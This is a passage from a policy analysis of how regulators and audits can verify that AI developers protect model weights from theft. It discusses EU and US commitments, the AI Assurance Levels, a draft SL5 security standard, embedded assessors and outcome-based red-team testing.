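
The code treats theft much more strictly than the American laws do. Signatories are to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it, even if no one has been hurt.

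The possible penalties also differ in size. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, August 2026) reported that the Commission had gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million. A developer cannot be fined just for breaking the voluntary code, but one that abandons the code must show in another way that it meets the Act.

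### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an AI safety accord on 29 September 2026. Its four layers are controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms less favorably as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

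The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to those reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

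These deadlines mostly require companies to have something in place. A company can meet the second one by signing a contract with an auditor, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline to finish. The auditors will also be in place a month before the standards have to exist. If a company's standards take effect on 31 January, even a short test covering three months of operation could not end before 30 April.

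None of the five dated commitments mentions model weights. A company could treat the protection of weights as one of its technical safety controls, and it would be useful for an auditor to ask whether it has. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing a date. The accord may still matter, because a company that has promised the president an audit would be embarrassed not to have one.

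### How deep an audit has to go

A law that requires only "an audit" does not specify how thorough the audit must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Time and access | Methods | Could it find a control that exists but does not operate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of one AI system through its software interface, and a few internal documents | Testing the system, reading documents, interviewing key staff | No. The auditor largely accepts the company's account |
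| AAL-2 | Months; sample logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, and comparing records and interviews with policy | Yes, in the areas it examines |
| AAL-3 | Several years; any system, process or decision | Continuous monitoring, and reviewing safety exceptions as managers grant them | Usually, unless someone has compromised the monitoring |
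| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and full access for several audit teams | Unannounced inspections, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | Yes, even if the company tries to hide it |

An AAL-1 auditor of the fictional developer would read the two-approval policy, hear from managers that staff follow it, and find nothing wrong. An AAL-2 auditor who chose to examine copying could find the 12 late approvals. They could still miss a checkpoint on a server outside their sample, because AAL-2 auditors assume that the areas they examine are typical and that the company is not deceiving them. Noticing that an administrator had switched the rule off for an hour in July would require the continuous monitoring of AAL-3. If that administrator could also edit the logs, noticing it might require AAL-4.

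Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they judged AAL-2 achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with substantial investment. AAL-1 may be worthwhile for finding dangerous abilities in a model, but a clean result is almost no evidence that the controls on its weights operate. Most of the methods they describe also concern the behaviour of models, so a regulator that adopted the levels would have to add the security tests it wanted at each.

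Auditors can also test the wrong systems. Brundage and colleagues warn of a "boundary mismatch", in which a company protects its public product well, with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leaves its training machines, experiment records and weight storage more exposed. An auditor who tests only the product can correctly report that it is secure even if a thief could steal the weights from storage. They note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

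It therefore recommends that auditors audit the company as a whole, including internal research models, intermediate checkpoints and weights transferred to a customer's data centre. A law could achieve part of this by requiring security audits to cover every place that holds weights, so that a developer could not limit the audit to the servers behind its product.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, data centres and government, wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft of a standard, takes controls from NIST's catalogue and adds requirements suited to model weights. It concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as shielded buildings and new security features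 in AI chips.

The draft would considerably strengthen the fictional developer's approval rule. At least one of the two approvers would need the highest of five internal clearances. The developer would also have to enforce the rule by technical means, for example by splitting a secret key so that neither approver could use it alone. This would prevent an engineer from copying the weights before getting approval.

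The weights would stay in isolated networks, each inside a single facility and open only to code that staff had tested and signed. Hardware would cap the data leaving each network, even if nobody noticed an attempted theft. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Those media could be used to get around the cap, so their handling needs controls that are just as strong.

The draft specifies much less about evidence that the controls operate. NIST's control against data theft requires organisations to test whether someone could get data out, at a frequency they choose. The draft sets neither a frequency for this test nor a figure for the cap. It includes nothing from NIST's groups of controls on security assessment and audit records, though it says that most controls from existing high-security standards are also necessary and describes plans to connect them in later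 versions. The developer's head of security or a site manager would certify each facility. The draft asks whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

It does call for strong evidence about the chips. Developers would test a sample before accepting them, for example by checking whether they reject unsigned code. Once in use, the chips would produce cryptographic proof of the software they had booted, and the developer would keep tamper-evident logs of continuous checks. This is better than sampling a year's records because the control produces evidence every time it runs. The evidence would not show whether an approver had looked at where a copy of the weights was going.

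The emphasis on design is reasonable for a first version. A developer can add a testing schedule in a month but can't add shielding to a finished data centre or a security feature to an existing chip.

### Assessors who work inside the company

Two developers have started to embed outside assessors in their companies for longer periods. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to examiners stationed in a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

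People who are present for months can learn things that yearly visitors would miss, such as what the night shift does when an approver is asleep. But neither arrangement appears to be an audit of weight security. The four organisations mainly study what models can do, how they behave and how they work internally. Broad access would help them examine how weights are protected, but someone also has to assign them that work and give them the security specialists to do it. A customer or government that wants to rely on these organisations should ask for the written scope and check whether it includes weight storage.

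Assessors whose accounts can reach the weights also add to the risk of theft and belong in the developer's count of people with access, because a thief could steal an assessor's login as easily as an engineer's.

### Whether to require an outcome

California and Illinois hold a developer to its own description of its controls. A law could instead require an outcome and let the developer choose its controls. For example, it could require developers to withstand attacks by an elite team that imitates a criminal syndicate and tries to steal a dummy file stored like the weights.

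The main advantage of such a duty is that it covers routes nobody thought to write a rule about. A forgotten checkpoint would count against the developer even if its framework never mentioned checkpoints. A developer that relied on a strict limit on outgoing data instead of an approval rule would get credit for that limit. The duty would also stay useful as attack methods changed. RAND's attacker classes would let a government set the same target for every developer.

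No test can prove that model weights are secure. Five failed attacks are compatible with a success rate as high as 45 per cent, so regulators should keep scrutinising developers that pass. If a successful test attack led to a large fine, developers would look for lenient testers. It would make more sense to penalise a developer for refusing a test, restricting it unreasonably, or leaving a known attack route open after a deadline. European financial regulators already come close to this, since their attack tests have no pass mark but firms must plan how to fix the weaknesses found.

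Audits would probably cost developers little relative to their revenue, so cost is a fairly weak objection to them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. For the smallest developer that the state laws cover, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The security itself costs more, especially if it slows researchers down. In Illinois, the maximum fine for a first missed audit is about the estimated price of one AAL-2 audit, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to buy a thorough one.

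Secrecy is a more serious problem, though more for the public than for auditors. Illinois lets developers keep documents on their premises and restrict note-taking, and Brundage and colleagues suggest lending auditors monitored devices and dividing sensitive work between teams. With such precautions, an auditor can see nearly everything. Outsiders may see very little, because both states let developers make redactions to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. Even the audit report that the Illinois attorney general can request may be redacted. A regulator with security-cleared staff and a right to the full text would be a better check.

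Audit findings can help attackers until the weaknesses they describe are fixed. A report that identifies a disabled alert, for example, could help thieves avoid detection, and an audit firm that holds files on several developers becomes a target itself. CISA can publish detailed accounts of its test attacks because it leaves out the organisations' names, but there are so few leading AI developers that readers could probably guess which one was tested.

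This is a good argument for withholding technical details, but not results. A developer could publish the class of attacker, the length and budget of the test, whether the team reached the dummy file, and how long the repairs took, without revealing how to get in. The regulator could receive the full findings at once and the public the results after, say, six months. The publication date should not depend on the repairs, because a developer that could keep a bad result secret until it fixed the problem would have a reason to delay the repairs.
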